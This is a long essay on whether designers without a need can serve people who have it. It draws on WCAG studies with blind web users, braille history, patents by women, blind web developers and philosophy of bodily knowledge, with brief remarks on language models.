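*Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (Power, Freire and colleagues, 2012) measured how well the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) cover the problems blind people have on the web. The researchers recruited 32 blind screen-reader users, 20 of them blind since birth. Ten people tested each of 16 websites on tasks such as booking concert tickets or finding information about council tax. Participants spoke their thoughts aloud and rated the severity of each problem they met. The researchers then checked whether a WCAG criterion directly addressed each problem and whether the page met that criterion.

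The participants met 1,383 problems and rated almost half of them major or catastrophic. WCAG 2.0 covered 50.4% of the total. Most of these covered problems, 42.0% of the total, arose on pages that broke the relevant criterion. The other 8.4% arose on pages that met it. (The paper's abstract turns this last group into "16.7% of websites", but the results show that 16.7% is its share of the covered problems.)

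The problems on pages that met the rules count most against the standard. In 117 cases participants had trouble telling where a link led, and in 41 of those the page met criterion 2.4.4. Participants also complained 31 times about videos without audio description, an extra soundtrack that describes what is happening on the screen. In 16 of those cases the website had supplied a written description instead, which level A allows but the blind participants did not consider equivalent. In the terms used earlier, the need had been noticed but wrongly described in WCAG.

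Many of the problems that no WCAG criterion addressed concerned content that was present but hard to find. In 99 cases, participants eventually found what they wanted somewhere they had not expected it, such as driving tips under a link called "Learn to Drive". In another 88, they confidently followed a link to a page that lacked what they expected. On a museum's website, for example, the page about an object did not list the room it was in. Other unaddressed problems involved slow pages, broken links and documents available in only one format.

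WCAG only partly covered some kinds of problem. Blind visitors looking for insurance plans had to listen to a long explanation of why insurance matters before reaching them. WCAG has a criterion about skipping blocks that recur on many pages, such as menus, but this explanation appeared on only one page. A sighted person would probably have scrolled past it, which may be why nobody had written a rule about it.

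Two other studies made similar comparisons. The Disability Rights Commission's *The Web* (2004) was a formal investigation of British websites, in which people with many kinds of disability attempted 913 tasks on 100 sites. According to the legal news service Out-Law, they identified 585 problems, and 45% of these violated none of the 65 checkpoints in WCAG 1.0. Rømen and Svanæs (2012), in *Validating WCAG versions 1.0 and 2.0 through usability testing with disabled users*, found that the guidelines covered a much smaller share of problems, but they tested only two websites with seven disabled participants. Adjusting for the small sample raised the share covered to only 42% for WCAG 1.0 and 49% for WCAG 2.0.

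| Study | Disabled participants | Websites | Covered by WCAG 1.0 | Covered by WCAG 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability Rights Commission | People with many kinds of disability | 100 | 55% | – |
| Rømen and Svanæs | 7 | 2 | 27% | about 32% |
| Power and colleagues | 32, all blind | 16 | 43.3% | 50.4% |

W3C disputed the Commission's conclusion, saying that its guidelines addressed 95% of the barriers in the report. A reply on W3C's mailing list contrasted this with the Commission's 45%. W3C's figure included two further sets of guidelines, one for browsers and similar software and one for website-building tools. *DRC recommendations on WCAG*, a message on the same list, called both statements correct, since the Commission had considered WCAG alone. It added that developers had barely heard of the other two sets. Guidelines can't make up for missing experience if developers don't know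 about them, so the Commission's figure is the better guide to what developers had to work with.

### Is a misplaced page an accessibility problem?

Some accessibility practitioners thought that Power and colleagues had asked too much of a standard. In an email discussion in May 2012, Andrew Kirkpatrick accepted that the participants' problems were real but doubted that all of them belonged in an accessibility standard. Léonie Watson pointed out that a slow page is slow for everyone, and asked whether guidelines would next have to cover factual errors. Gunnarsson (2012) called the research "a good usability study, but not a good accessibility one". He wondered whether participants knew how to use headings, and described a page on which a screen-reader user might press the down arrow almost 80 times to reach an article instead of jumping to it. He also noticed that the paper was an untagged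 PDF, which lacks the structure that screen readers rely on, so even specialists who know the rules can forget to apply them.

There is a good practical reason for standards to leave out problems such as a visitor being unable to find driving tips on a website. Laws need rules that inspectors can apply consistently, and nobody can specify in advance where every visitor will look. This justifies limiting the standard, but the website remains just as hard to use for the person who can't find the tips.

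Power and colleagues reply that an accessible web is one that disabled people can use, so every problem they meet counts. They also cite earlier research in which blind people rated the problems they shared with sighted people as significantly more severe. This is plausible because a sighted visitor who lands on the wrong page can usually tell at a glance, while a blind visitor may have to listen to much of it first.

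The dispute also affects the coverage figure less than one might expect. Power and colleagues list six kinds of problem that WCAG 2.0 never covered, the same ones the practitioners argued about. They account for 256 of the 1,383 problems. Excluding them would raise coverage from 50% to about 62%, still leaving more than a third of the remaining problems without a rule.

A better argument for WCAG is that websites that followed its first version caused fewer problems. In Power and colleagues' results, the 12 websites that conformed to WCAG 1.0 at level A or AA averaged 65 problems each, while the four that failed averaged 151, a statistically significant difference. However, the four were Ticketmaster, Ford, the British Museum and NHS Direct, which may have had more problems because they were more complicated than the rest.

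The researchers found no significant difference for WCAG 2.0 and concluded that conforming to it at level A does not mean that users will meet fewer problems. That conclusion is too strong, because a real benefit could easily fail to reach significance with only 16 websites. Conforming websites averaged 59 problems and the others 108, if three that each missed level A by a single fault are counted as conforming, as they were in the researchers' analysis. The number of different criteria a website violated also correlated with the number of problems per user (r = 0.54, excluding Ticketmaster as an outlier).

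Still, a site with fewer problems overall can have more catastrophic ones. Participants met 54 problems on Digizen, one of the three near misses, and rated 31 of them catastrophic. Ticketmaster had 198 problems, but participants rated only 28 catastrophic.

### How well auditors and programs apply the rules

So far, careful researchers have applied the rules, but an airline would more likely hire an accessibility auditor, and auditors make mistakes. In *Testability and validity of WCAG 2.0*, Brajnik, Yilmaz and Harper (2010) asked 22 experts and 27 non-experts to evaluate four fairly complex web pages. The experts missed 32% of the true problems, and 20% of the problems they reported were false. Non-experts missed 49%, and 42% of their reports were false.

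The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.0 were supposed to include only testable criteria, meaning that at least 80% of knowledgeable inspectors would agree on whether a page meets them. In an earlier experiment, about half the criteria fell short. *Is accessibility conformance an elusive property?* (Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper, 2012) followed up with 25 experienced evaluators and found that agreement averaged 70–75% and almost never reached 80%. The best option was to combine the reports of two experienced evaluators who worked separately, which caught at most 76% of the true problems.

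If WCAG covers half of users' problems and an expert catches about two thirds of those, an audit would find roughly a third of the total (0.504 × 0.68 ≈ 0.34). That estimate is too high, because some of the covered problems arose on pages that met the relevant criterion, and an auditor checking only for violations would not report them. Counting only problems on pages that violated the criterion lowers the estimate to about 29% for an expert (0.42 × 0.68) and about 21% for a non-expert.

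The calculation is an illustration, since it combines results from two studies of different websites. It assumes that auditors are as good at catching the violations that trouble blind users as they are at catching violations in general. If they notice serious barriers more easily than trivial ones, the result is too pessimistic. The calculation also assumes that auditors report only violations, when a good auditor might well mention a confusing menu that breaks no rule. And it counts all problems equally, so it does not show how many customers would still be unable to book a flight.

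Automated checkers are cheaper and cover less. *InterA11y* (2026) cites an analysis in which WAVE, the program that WebAIM uses, covered only 13 of WCAG's 86 criteria, and another in which widely used checkers together covered one sixth. Checkers may find a larger share of users' problems than these figures suggest, because the criteria a program can test include some that websites violate very often. But a developer who sees a clean report has still learned little about the site's compliance with most of the criteria.

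### The rules and the web in 2026

WebAIM's survey of a million home pages shows how often developers fail even the checks that a program can do. Ott (2026), in *This, Still Not for Everyone*, summarises eight years of results. In 2019, 97.8% of the pages had detectable violations of WCAG. The figure fell to 94.8% in 2025 and rose to 95.9% in 2026, a change Ott thinks a statistician would call normal variation. Six faults, the same ones throughout the eight years, account for 96% of the errors: low contrast, missing descriptions of images, missing form labels, empty links, empty buttons and pages that don't specify their language.

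A developer can fix an empty button without lived experience of blindness. A standard can describe a need to people who don't share it, but it can't make a company treat that need as important. In the 2012 results too, five out of six problems covered by a rule arose on pages that broke it, so the biggest immediate gain would come from following existing rules.

It also doesn't guarantee that developers understand what they are copying. Ott reports that the use of ARIA, code that describes parts of a page to screen readers and similar software, rose by 27% in a year. In the 2025 scan, WebAIM found an average of 57 errors on home pages that used ARIA and 27 on those that did not. WebAIM cautions that pages with ARIA are also more complex, so ARIA may not be the cause of the difference. But it found that 35% of menus built with ARIA introduced barriers because developers had left out other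 code the menus need. Someone who has never listened to a screen reader could easily make that mistake without noticing.

The coverage figures are older than the survey. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) still relies on Power and colleagues' estimate of about half, measured against WCAG 2.0. Later versions have added criteria, including one about announcing status messages, which should help with some of the 72 cases in which participants got too little feedback after an action. None of the additions requires content to be where people expect it. W3C is writing a replacement, WCAG 3, which was still a working draft in September 2026, according to W3C's *Current Work*. AbilityNet's *WCAG 3.0 overview and update 2026* (2026) gives 2028 as the earliest date for a final version. ISO's *Information technology — W3C Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2* (2025) states that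 the guidelines cannot meet the needs of people with "all types, degrees, and combinations of disability".

Recent research finds the same gap between passing a test and being usable. Era, Zaman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Checklist Compliance*, ran automated tools on 207 Bangladeshi websites and surveyed 103 young adults. Neither government nor private websites did consistently better in the automated tests, but the users clearly preferred the private ones. The researchers did not select these users for disability, so the study is better evidence of the tools' limits than of disabled people's needs. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) explains that when a cookie notice has no heading and isn't the first thing a screen reader reaches, blind visitors must search the whole page for it or miss it entirely, along with the privacy choice it offers.

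Better rules can help narrow the gap. Ge, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *A11yLTLNav*, collected the failures reported in 56 earlier studies and turned some of them into rules about how a page should behave over time. Suppose a customer presses a button and a calendar opens in front of the booking form. Every date has a correct label, but her keyboard still controls the form, so she may be unable to reach the calendar. A checker that inspects the page at a single moment finds nothing wrong. Ge and colleagues' rule requires keyboard control to move into such a window whenever one opens. Their program presses keys at random and checks for violations.

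On 31 websites that imitated real ones, the program reported 309 failures, 274 of them correctly, which was more than any of the checkers Ge and colleagues compared it with. This improves how a standard can convey users' experience, since each rule began with a problem that researchers had documented among blind or keyboard-only users. But the program can test only what a browser reveals. Whether the driving tips are in the right place depends on what a visitor is trying to do and where she expects to find them. Ge and colleagues leave failures of that kind to studies with real users.

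## Do people who have the need find and solve problems that others miss?

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) cover only about half of the problems blind people have on the web, so an airline might do better to have blind people test its booking form, or to hire blind developers to build it, than to rely on the guidelines alone. Both ideas assume that people who have a need notice things about it that others miss. The evidence mostly supports this, but how much these people contribute depends on whether they have any power over the result and on how others collect their knowledge.

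### Blind reviewers and sighted developers

*Is your web page accessible?* (Mankoff, Fait and Tran, 2005) compared several ways of finding accessibility problems on websites. A set of University of Washington course slides, *Comparing Assessment Techniques* (2023), describes the procedure. Five blind people who used the screen reader JAWS first tried one task on each of four sites while thinking aloud: planning a bus trip, finding names on a page, registering for a class and searching for groceries. The researchers counted only accessibility problems, such as a pop-up window that forced someone to ask for sighted help, and left out a complaint about an annoying slogan. They found between three and ten problems per site and judged every other method against these.

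Then 18 web developers reviewed the same pages. None had ever built an accessible website, but all first learned the most important rules of the WCAG 1.0 accessibility guidelines, and eight also had about 15 minutes of instruction and practice with a screen reader. Nine blind people with experience using the JAWS screen reader did the tasks remotely and emailed the researchers about any problems. The researchers also ran an automated checker called Bobby.

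Together, several sighted developers using a screen reader found about half of the known problems. The remote blind reviewers were among the least effective. The known problems fell into nine kinds, such as missing directions and poorly named links or fields. Developers found eight of these kinds, with or without a screen reader, while the remote reviewers found six and Bobby found one.

These results don't show that blind people are bad at noticing barriers. Five of the nine remote reviewers could not complete one of their four tasks, and someone who can't get past the second field of a form can't report what is wrong with the fifth. A sighted developer can look over the whole page. The remote reviewers also had to recognise each problem, remember it and explain it in an email, whereas the five people in the original sessions only had to use the websites and say what they were thinking.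 Some faults are also hard for the people they affect to detect. If a page gives a warning only in an image with no description, a blind visitor may never know the warning exists.

The list of barriers used to score the remote reviewers may have put them at a further disadvantage. Five users are too few to run into every rare barrier, and a remote reviewer who reported one that the users had missed would probably have got no credit, because it wasn't on the list.

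Still, the results suggest that people without a need can find some of the problems faced by those who have it. A short lesson with a screen reader helped sighted developers far more than half an hour in a blindfold helped the students who poured water, probably because the screen reader gave the developers the same information about the page that a blind visitor gets. But the developers were looking for problems that blind people had already revealed, and even together they missed about half.

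Their severity ratings also did not correlate with how severe the problems had been for the blind users. A team that can find problems but can't rank them may spend its two weeks on the wrong ones, so even a team with skilled reviewers has good reason to watch blind people use the form. The slides call the study "very old" and say that current guidelines cover many, perhaps all, of its nine kinds of problem. Today's developers might therefore find more problems, but nothing in the newer guidelines would make them better at judging severity.

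### How blind students got a writing system

Testers can comment only on what someone has already decided to build. In the first schools for blind children, sighted educators made that decision, and most of them chose raised print. Valentin Haüy, who founded the Paris school in the 1780s, embossed ordinary letters on paper for his pupils to trace with their fingers. American Printing House's *Blindness History Basics* notes that these books were slow to read and that the format gave pupils no way to write. In 1832 the Society of Arts for Scotland held a competition for the best raised type, and a set of Roman capitals won against 14 other entries, according to Europeana's *Before Braille* (2020).

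Irwin's *War of the Dots* (1955) says Roman letters were popular because sighted teachers could read them without training, and because people thought blind pupils would be less set apart if they used much the same letters as everyone else. Belonging is a social need, but the letters made reading harder for the pupils. In the early 1860s William Bell Wait, the sighted head of a New York school, realised that many blind children had great difficulty with raised letters, and that many people who had lost their sight as adults could not learn them at all. Pierre Villey, a blind French philosopher, called the mistake "talking to the fingers the language of the eye", according to the American Foundation for the Blind's *Language of the Fingers*.

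Fingertips pick up less detail than eyes do. In *Analysis of tactile and visual confusion matrices*, Loomis had people identify capital letters and braille characters by touch, and by sight with the fine detail blurred away. They made very similar mistakes both ways. A sighted teacher could therefore have learned something about why raised print is hard to read by touch by looking at an out-of-focus page, though this is only a rough model. Fluent braille readers keep their fingers moving and recognise patterns of texture more than shapes, according to *Braille* (Englebretson, 2026).

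Charles Barbier, the first person to propose a code for blind readers that did not imitate printed letters, was also sighted. Campsie (2021), in *Charles Barbier*, examined his letters and publications and found that he had designed the code for blind people. *Language of the Fingers* repeats the popular story that he was an officer in Napoleon's army who wanted soldiers to read messages in the dark, but he was a captain for only two days.

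Barbier arranged the alphabet in a grid of five rows and five columns. He wrote each letter as two columns of raised dots. The number of dots in the first gave the letter's row in the grid, and the number in the second gave its column, so a reader only had to remember the grid and count the dots. He also invented a blunt punch and a grooved ruler so that blind people could make the dots themselves. When he published the method in 1815, he had not tried it with any blind people, and he admitted that only schools for the blind could establish how well it worked.

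The Paris school's students began using Barbier's method in 1821 and realised that they could take notes and read them back. Until then, the school had taught them to write only so that they could communicate with sighted people. One student, Louis Braille, learned to write letters to his parents but could not read what he had written. The students also seem to have ignored the part of the method that Barbier valued most, which was writing words as they sounded so that people would not have to learn to spell. The students already knew the alphabet and used that instead.

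They also found that Barbier's letters could have too many dots to fit easily under a fingertip, which made reading slow. With the support of other students and teachers, Braille developed a code based on a cell of six dots, three high and two wide, and gave each letter its own pattern. Readers could feel a whole letter at once with one finger, and the code also worked for mathematics and music. Braille published it in 1829. Barbier heard about it four years later and congratulated Braille, but he kept publishing his own methods in ordinary print, which the blind people he wanted to reach could not read.

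A sighted man thus took arguably the hardest step, giving up the shapes of letters, through general reasoning about language. The blind students worked out what the invention was good for and adapted it to their fingers. Neither contribution would have been enough alone. But this history is selective evidence, because people remember Braille because it succeeded, and nobody has counted the blind inventors whose codes failed.

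Braille's success with blind readers did not ensure that schools would adopt it, because blind readers did not run the schools. Students in Missouri took to braille with delight and reportedly used it to pass love letters that their teachers could not read. Other American schools confiscated the equipment for writing it. *Language of the Fingers* suggests that teachers found it easier to correct work they could read by sight, and may have feared losing their jobs to blind people, who could teach braille themselves.

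### Testing the rival codes

By the late 19th century, American educators were arguing mainly about which dot code to use. Wait had published New York Point, which saved paper by making letters two dots high and one to four dots wide. Joel Smith, a blind teacher of piano tuning, had rearranged Braille's alphabet so that the most common letters in English had the fewest dots, and his version became known as American braille. School superintendents fought over the two codes for decades. Irwin estimates that probably no more than a tenth of the superintendents at one heated meeting in 1910 could read either code.

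At a public hearing in New York in 1909, the most damaging exhibit against New York Point, a raised-dot script for blind readers, was a title page printed in ordinary ink. It had no capital letters, because publishers usually left them out of New York Point books, and sighted people in the audience were stunned by how illiterate it looked. Helen Keller, the deafblind author, raised the same objection in a letter to the hearing, but she added a reason that sighted people could not have known from their own reading. She wrote that New York Point tired her finger more because it had to travel across wider letters.

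A committee of five blind people, formed in 1905, tested whether the width of characters affected reading speed. They prepared one sheet of characters up to three dots high, as in braille, and another with the same number of characters up to three dots wide, as in New York Point. Readers called out the number of dots in each character as quickly as they could while being timed. They did not need to know which letter a character stood for, so knowing one code did not directly help them. Several dozen people took the test, and the tall characters were faster to read, even in places where most people used New York Point.

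Two of the committee's members at first supported New York Point, but both changed their minds. At a convention in 1909, several superintendents denounced the committee's methods and motives. The critics were right that the committee had tested few readers, as the committee itself admitted. In 1911 its members asked for money for larger tests. The convention, about half of whose members were blind, pledged $1,500 within an hour, including five dollars from a man with a pension of $150 a year.

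*Investigative Approaches to Study Braille Reading* describes a later test, in 1913, in which people read a list of 160 braille characters aloud as fast as they could. According to a student project for National History Day, that year's tests favoured British braille over both American codes, and Wait complained that the choice of letters had helped braille. American schools adopted a code very close to the British one in 1917.

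The committee's lived experience helped it choose a question worth testing. But its five blind readers started out supporting three different codes, so having the need was not enough to know which one was best.

### Kerbs in Norwich

Someone who designs for others can also ask them what they need before building anything. The British architect Selwyn Goldsmith interviewed wheelchair users in Norwich in 1967. His research led to the dropped kerb, a short ramp where the pavement meets the road, and the city installed 15 of them. Goldsmith later realised how much they also helped people with pushchairs.

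Polio had paralysed the right side of Goldsmith's body in 1956, and he had already written a design manual for architects on access to buildings, but he still interviewed wheelchair users. The couples who predicted each other's opinions also did much better by asking than by imagining. But researchers had given the couples their questions, while an interviewer has to think of asking wheelchair users about kerbs or let them choose the subject. Goldsmith's disability may have helped him do this, although one successful project can't show how much.

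### Who invents for women?

Patents provide a larger body of evidence on who notices which problems. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) analysed all United States biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010 and found that patents by all-female teams were 35% more likely than those by all-male teams to focus on women's health. They used a National Library of Medicine program to label the subjects of 441,504 patents from their titles, abstracts and opening summaries, as Koning explains in *Too few women get to invent* (The Conversation). Inventions by mostly male teams more often concerned erections and the prostate than the menopause and the cervix.

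An earlier version of the research, *Female Inventors and Inventions* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2019), separates teams by the role women had in them.

| Inventors, compared with all-male teams | How much more likely to focus on women | Version of the research |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 35% | 2021 |
| At least one woman | about 20% | 2019 |
| A woman as lead inventor | 27% | 2019 |
| Women only in other roles | 14% | 2019 |

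These are relative differences, and the absolute differences are smaller. In the 2019 analysis, 12.8% of all patents had a female focus. If the figure for all-male teams was about 12%, a 35% increase would bring it to about 16%, and roughly five in six patents by all-female teams would still not have a female focus. Men also did much of the work on women's health. In 2010, about 35% of biomedical patents had at least one female inventor. If those patents were 20% more likely to have a female focus, all-male teams would still have produced about three fifths of the patents with that focus.

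The difference is modest, but Koning and his colleagues calculate that if men and women had been equally represented among inventors, there would have been about 6,500 more inventions focused on women over 35 years, an increase of 12%.

Women may invent for women more often partly because they choose to work in fields such as gynaecology, where anyone would invent for women. When the researchers compared patents within ever narrower areas, down to 1,571 categories that distinguish, for example, between two irregular heart rhythms, the association between women inventors and inventions for women shrank by at most about a third. Women working on a condition that affects both sexes were still more likely than men to invent something specifically for women. IESE's *Patently underrepresented* (2021), an article from Samila's business school, concludes that women invent more for women both because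 they more often work in such fields and because they spot more opportunities in other fields.

However, the researchers acknowledge that they can't make direct causal claims. Inventors are not randomly assigned to be women, and no outside event changed the number of female inventors without changing anything else. Growing demand for treatments for women, for example, might have attracted both female inventors and investment to the same research. They tried to account for demand by estimating it from patents on surgery and instruments, since the number of women leading such work had hardly changed. The association between female inventors and drugs for women remained almost the same, which makes demand a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

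The study also can't distinguish between noticing a problem and caring about it. A man may know that endometriosis is painful and still choose to work on the prostate. And sex is a crude substitute for having a need, since most women have never had the disease a given patent treats. IESE mentions an entrepreneur who invented a tool for detecting ovarian cancer after her own cancer scare, which fits the idea well. But according to Koning, the ophthalmologist Patricia Bath invented a laser treatment for cataracts after observing that Black Americans were twice as likely as white Americans to go blind. Bath was Black herself, but she was led to the invention by a pattern in other people's health, which someone without cataracts could see.

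Women's roles on a team also seem to matter. *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2020) found that when the share of female inventors in a research area rose by ten percentage points, the share of patents focused on women rose by 1.2 points, but only through teams led by women. Areas with more women in supporting roles did not produce more of these patents. The patents those women worked on did tend to focus on women's health, but perhaps men would have done the same work without them. Similarly, an airline that hires a blind tester and lets her comment only on finished pages should not expect her to change what it builds.

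### Blind developers and sighted visitors

So far, the people without the need have mostly been sighted or male, and they have designed for people whom existing designs neglect. The opposite case is rarer and in some ways more informative. In *DesignChecker*, Huh and Pavel (2024) interviewed nine blind and low-vision web developers and analysed 20 websites built by such developers. Five interviewees were totally blind, and the other four were legally blind, some with a little useful sight. All nine built websites for both sighted and blind visitors.

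All nine blind participants recognised that sighted visitors have needs too, and wanted their websites to look good. One said that if he asked sighted people to make their sites accessible, he should return the favour. Blind people are surrounded by sighted people, who designed most of what they use, so they can hardly forget that others see, whereas a sighted developer can easily go for years without thinking about screen readers.

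The developers also did much of the work well. Huh and Pavel describe the websites as highly accessible, and several developers built sites professionally. They could write code for a layout, check the order in which a screen reader reads a page, and find the exact value of a colour. One used an add-on that turns colour values into sounds.

But they could not judge the result. The man with the add-on said he could use it to check whether a change had taken effect, but it did not help him decide what to change. Another had read many documents about design and still did not know when to use borders or margins. These developers knew a lot about how websites look, but a person can know that a background is blue without knowing whether the page looks cluttered.

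Two researchers experienced in critiquing web designs reviewed the 20 sites. On average, they found about four places per site where text was hard to read, often because it was too small, and four where elements were badly aligned. They rated colour harmony good on two sites, moderate on 11 and weak on seven. One combination was saturated yellow text on a blue background. Yellow on blue usually has plenty of contrast, so a developer who knew only the rule about contrast would have good reason to choose it.

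Some of these faults frustrate needs and others only wants. Text that is too small to read excludes people, while an ugly shade of blue seldom does. The analysis had no comparison group of websites by sighted developers, so it can't show that blind developers do worse. Low contrast is also common in WebAIM's scans, and sighted people presumably built most of those pages. But blind developers, unlike sighted ones, can't discover such a fault by looking.

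Their workarounds have something in common with sighted designers' methods. One developer with some remaining sight gave elements very thick borders and strong contrast so that he could review the page himself, which meant he was fitting the design to his own eyes. Five chose ready-made templates for their accessibility and function, without considering appearance. One of them picked a template at random, assuming its sighted creator had done a good job.

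Eight of the nine asked sighted people to review their work, but the reviews were of limited help. A reviewer would say that a page "doesn't look good now", and the developer would have to ask what was wrong and then work out which line of code to change. Reviewers were sometimes too kind to be useful. One developer pointed out that he could ask for an opinion, as the couples did, but could not check it, because he had no way of telling whether the reviewer had good taste.

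In the more successful arrangements, a sighted person made the visual decisions instead of commenting on them afterwards. Two developers had a designer or client specify the appearance in detail, down to a grey button with rounded corners, and then wrote the code for it. Another asked a sighted person to find a template that looked clean and elegant and add the labels his screen reader needed, then filled in the content himself.

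Huh and Pavel built a browser extension called DesignChecker to give developers more specific feedback. It compares a page with design guidelines, a website of the developer's choice and typical sites of the same kind. It lists the code that causes each problem and suggests new values. Eight blind developers each worked with both the extension and their usual tools. They resolved an average of 6.6 design issues with DesignChecker and 2.8 with their usual tools. They also felt more confident and less frustrated with the extension.

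The test favoured the extension, because the practice websites were modelled on blind developers' blogs and the extension looks for faults that are common on such sites. Even so, following all of its suggestions did not always improve a page, and written standards have the same limits. On one site, extra space around the text in a login box pushed the words "Lost Password" onto two lines, and the extension's next suggestion conflicted with the first. Another page ended up better aligned but less balanced than the blind developer's original.

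Blind developers are the nearest human parallel to a language model that writes a web page without seeing it. Both have learned about appearance from other people's descriptions and rules, and both can write competent code for a page they can't inspect. DesignChecker uses a language model, GPT-4, to turn colour codes into names such as "soft pastel blue" and to suggest better colours and fonts. The parallel is incomplete, because the developers knew what they couldn't judge and most looked for someone who could. One had also planned layouts from his memory of web development before he lost his sight.

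### One person with a need does not speak for everyone

Blind developers would not all make the same website for blind visitors either. Blindness is a spectrum, as Englebretson points out, but most braille research has focused on people born totally blind, and much less on people who learn braille after years of reading print or who use both. Some braille readers use one finger and others use several on both hands, and their speed and skill vary for reasons researchers do not yet fully understand.

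This variety explains why Moon type, a simplified raised alphabet, survived after braille became the standard. Its letters resemble Roman capitals with some lines removed, so it suited people who had lost their sight late in life and remembered print. It also suited people whose fingertips were too hardened for small dots. The committee of blind experts that tested the dot codes recognised this and did not try to replace Moon type. Louis Braille, blind since early childhood, might have seen no reason to keep any raised letters if he had judged them only by his own needs.

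Helen Keller dealt with the same problem by saying whom she was speaking for. She told the New York hearing that she could read all the systems herself but was concerned about the many blind people who could not. Expertise can separate a person from others with the same need, so experienced screen-reader users can't stand in for beginners when testing a booking form.

Groups with different needs can also want opposite things from the same design. A blind pedestrian may use a cane to find the edge of the pavement, and a dropped kerb removes that edge where people cross the road. Wheelchair users have no particular reason to mention this in an interview about kerbs. Many crossings now have textured paving that blind pedestrians can feel through a cane or their shoes, which can help them without putting the step back.

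## How much can be learned about bodily experience without having it?

Some of the blind web developers could look up the exact value of a colour but could not tell whether it suited the page. Several philosophers have argued that books and conversation always leave out something that only experience can supply. A language model relies almost entirely on other people's descriptions, so it matters whether it could meet people's needs without the missing part.

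### Feeling a need and predicting what it requires

Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) uses bats as its example because they perceive the world mainly by sonar, which people do not have. A person can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in her mouth and hanging upside down all day. Nagel argued that this tells her only what it would be like for her to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. He thought studying the bat's brain would not help either, because anyone can learn facts about a brain from the outside, while the bat's experience exists only from the bat's point of view. He also thought the same gap could separate two people if one had been deaf and blind from birth.

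Frank Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, imagined a scientist, Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision from a black-and-white television. She knows what happens in people's eyes and brains when they look at the sky, and why they then call it blue. Then she leaves the room and sees colour for herself. It seems obvious that she learns something, so Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts. David Lewis and others replied that Mary learns no new fact and only gains abilities, such as being able to imagine red. Jackson later gave up the argument, but on both his original view and Lewis's, Mary lacked something while she was in the room.

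A system without a body may be able to predict what a bodily need requires even if it cannot know what the need feels like. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone doesn't know how it feels, but she can predict that her patient will want strong pain relief and may be unable to lie still for a scan.

Mary's story depends on the two claims being separate. Before she leaves the room, she can work out which lines on a railway map a colour-blind passenger will confuse and which inks would solve the problem, because she already knows every physical fact about colour vision. Jackson even held that the felt qualities of experience have no effect on the physical world, which would mean that knowing about them could not improve any prediction of what people do. Few philosophers would go that far. Nagel also thought it might be possible to explain a good deal about seeing, especially its structure,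 to someone blind from birth, though the explanation would eventually reach a limit.

Someone who doesn't know how a need feels may still be able to predict what it requires. But unlike any real learner, Mary in the thought experiment knows everything about the physics and biology of colour. Having felt a need may help someone with incomplete information, even if people use their experience of hunger badly when they aren't hungry. Experiments are needed to find out how far descriptions can replace that experience.

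In *What Computers Can't Do*, Hubert Dreyfus (1972) argued that human needs organise a situation, making some facts matter more than others, before any reasoning starts. Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's flight at midnight. She is hungry and exhausted, so the closed café and the benches with armrests that stop people lying down matter to her at once, but the patterned carpet doesn't. Dreyfus argued that a computer gets the facts without this organisation, so a programmer has to give it rules about which ones are relevant. But which rule applies depends on the situation, so the program needs more rules for choosing among its rules, and so on without end.

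Accounting for a need includes noticing it unprompted, and Dreyfus's argument casts doubt on whether a system without a body can do that. Separating feeling a need from predicting it does not answer his argument. A system might answer the question "What does a stranded traveller need?" very well, yet when a traveller asks it only to rebook her, it might put her on a flight at six in the morning and never mention where she could sleep.

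His endless series of rules is less of a problem for language models than it was for the programs of 1972, because nobody writes rules of relevance for a language model. It learns from text what people tend to mention in which circumstances, and after enough accounts of nights in airports it may well bring up hotels. But this knowledge is second-hand, and the model has no hunger or tiredness of its own to remind it of things people did not bother to write down. Some researchers want to give AI systems internal states to regulate, partly for reasons like this.

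### What people blind from birth know about the visible world

Kelli, a four-year-old blind from birth, knew what looking meant for her and that it meant something else for her mother. When the psychologists Landau and Gleitman told her to look, she held out her hands. When they asked her to make sure her mother couldn't see an object, she put it in her pocket. Kelli is a good counterexample to the view of educational psychologists in the 1930s, who called blind people's words for visible things "verbalisms", meaning words without real content. John Locke had a similar view. He thought that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow but might suppose that yellow was a texture.

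Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) tested adults' knowledge of such words in much more detail in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*. They asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people to rate how similar verbs were in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person rated about 2,000 pairs, such as "to peek" and "to stare", which took six to eight hours. They also collected ratings from 266 other sighted people online, because sighted people disagree among themselves too.

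They compared the groups by rank correlation, which is 1 if two groups put the pairs in the same order of similarity and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For verbs of looking, the blind participants' average ratings correlated with those of the online group at 0.81, and the sighted participants' at 0.84. For verbs of light, such as "to glow" and "to sparkle", the correlations were 0.93 for the blind participants and 0.91 for the sighted. The blind participants therefore agreed with the online group, who were also sighted, about as closely as the sighted participants did. Both blind and sighted participants separated long, intense looks from quick ones, and arranged the verbs of light by how bright and how steady the light was.

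Bedny and colleagues argue that the blind participants had learned more than which words tend to occur together. They point out that similarity ratings of this kind predict how people do on other tasks involving the same concepts, that blind people use visual words sensibly in conversation, and that blind and sighted people use the same brain regions when they draw conclusions from sentences about seeing. Language models certainly learn which words occur together, and critics object that they learn nothing more.

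People talk about what a hippopotamus looks like less often than they use words for seeing. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 blind and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals, in braille or print, into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' piles correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour.

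This order is surprising if blind people learn about animals by remembering what sighted people tell them. Blind and sighted people agreed most about shape, even though colour is the easiest of the three to describe. Sighted participants labelled their colour piles with a word or two that nearly all of them shared, but their labels for shape were long and varied.

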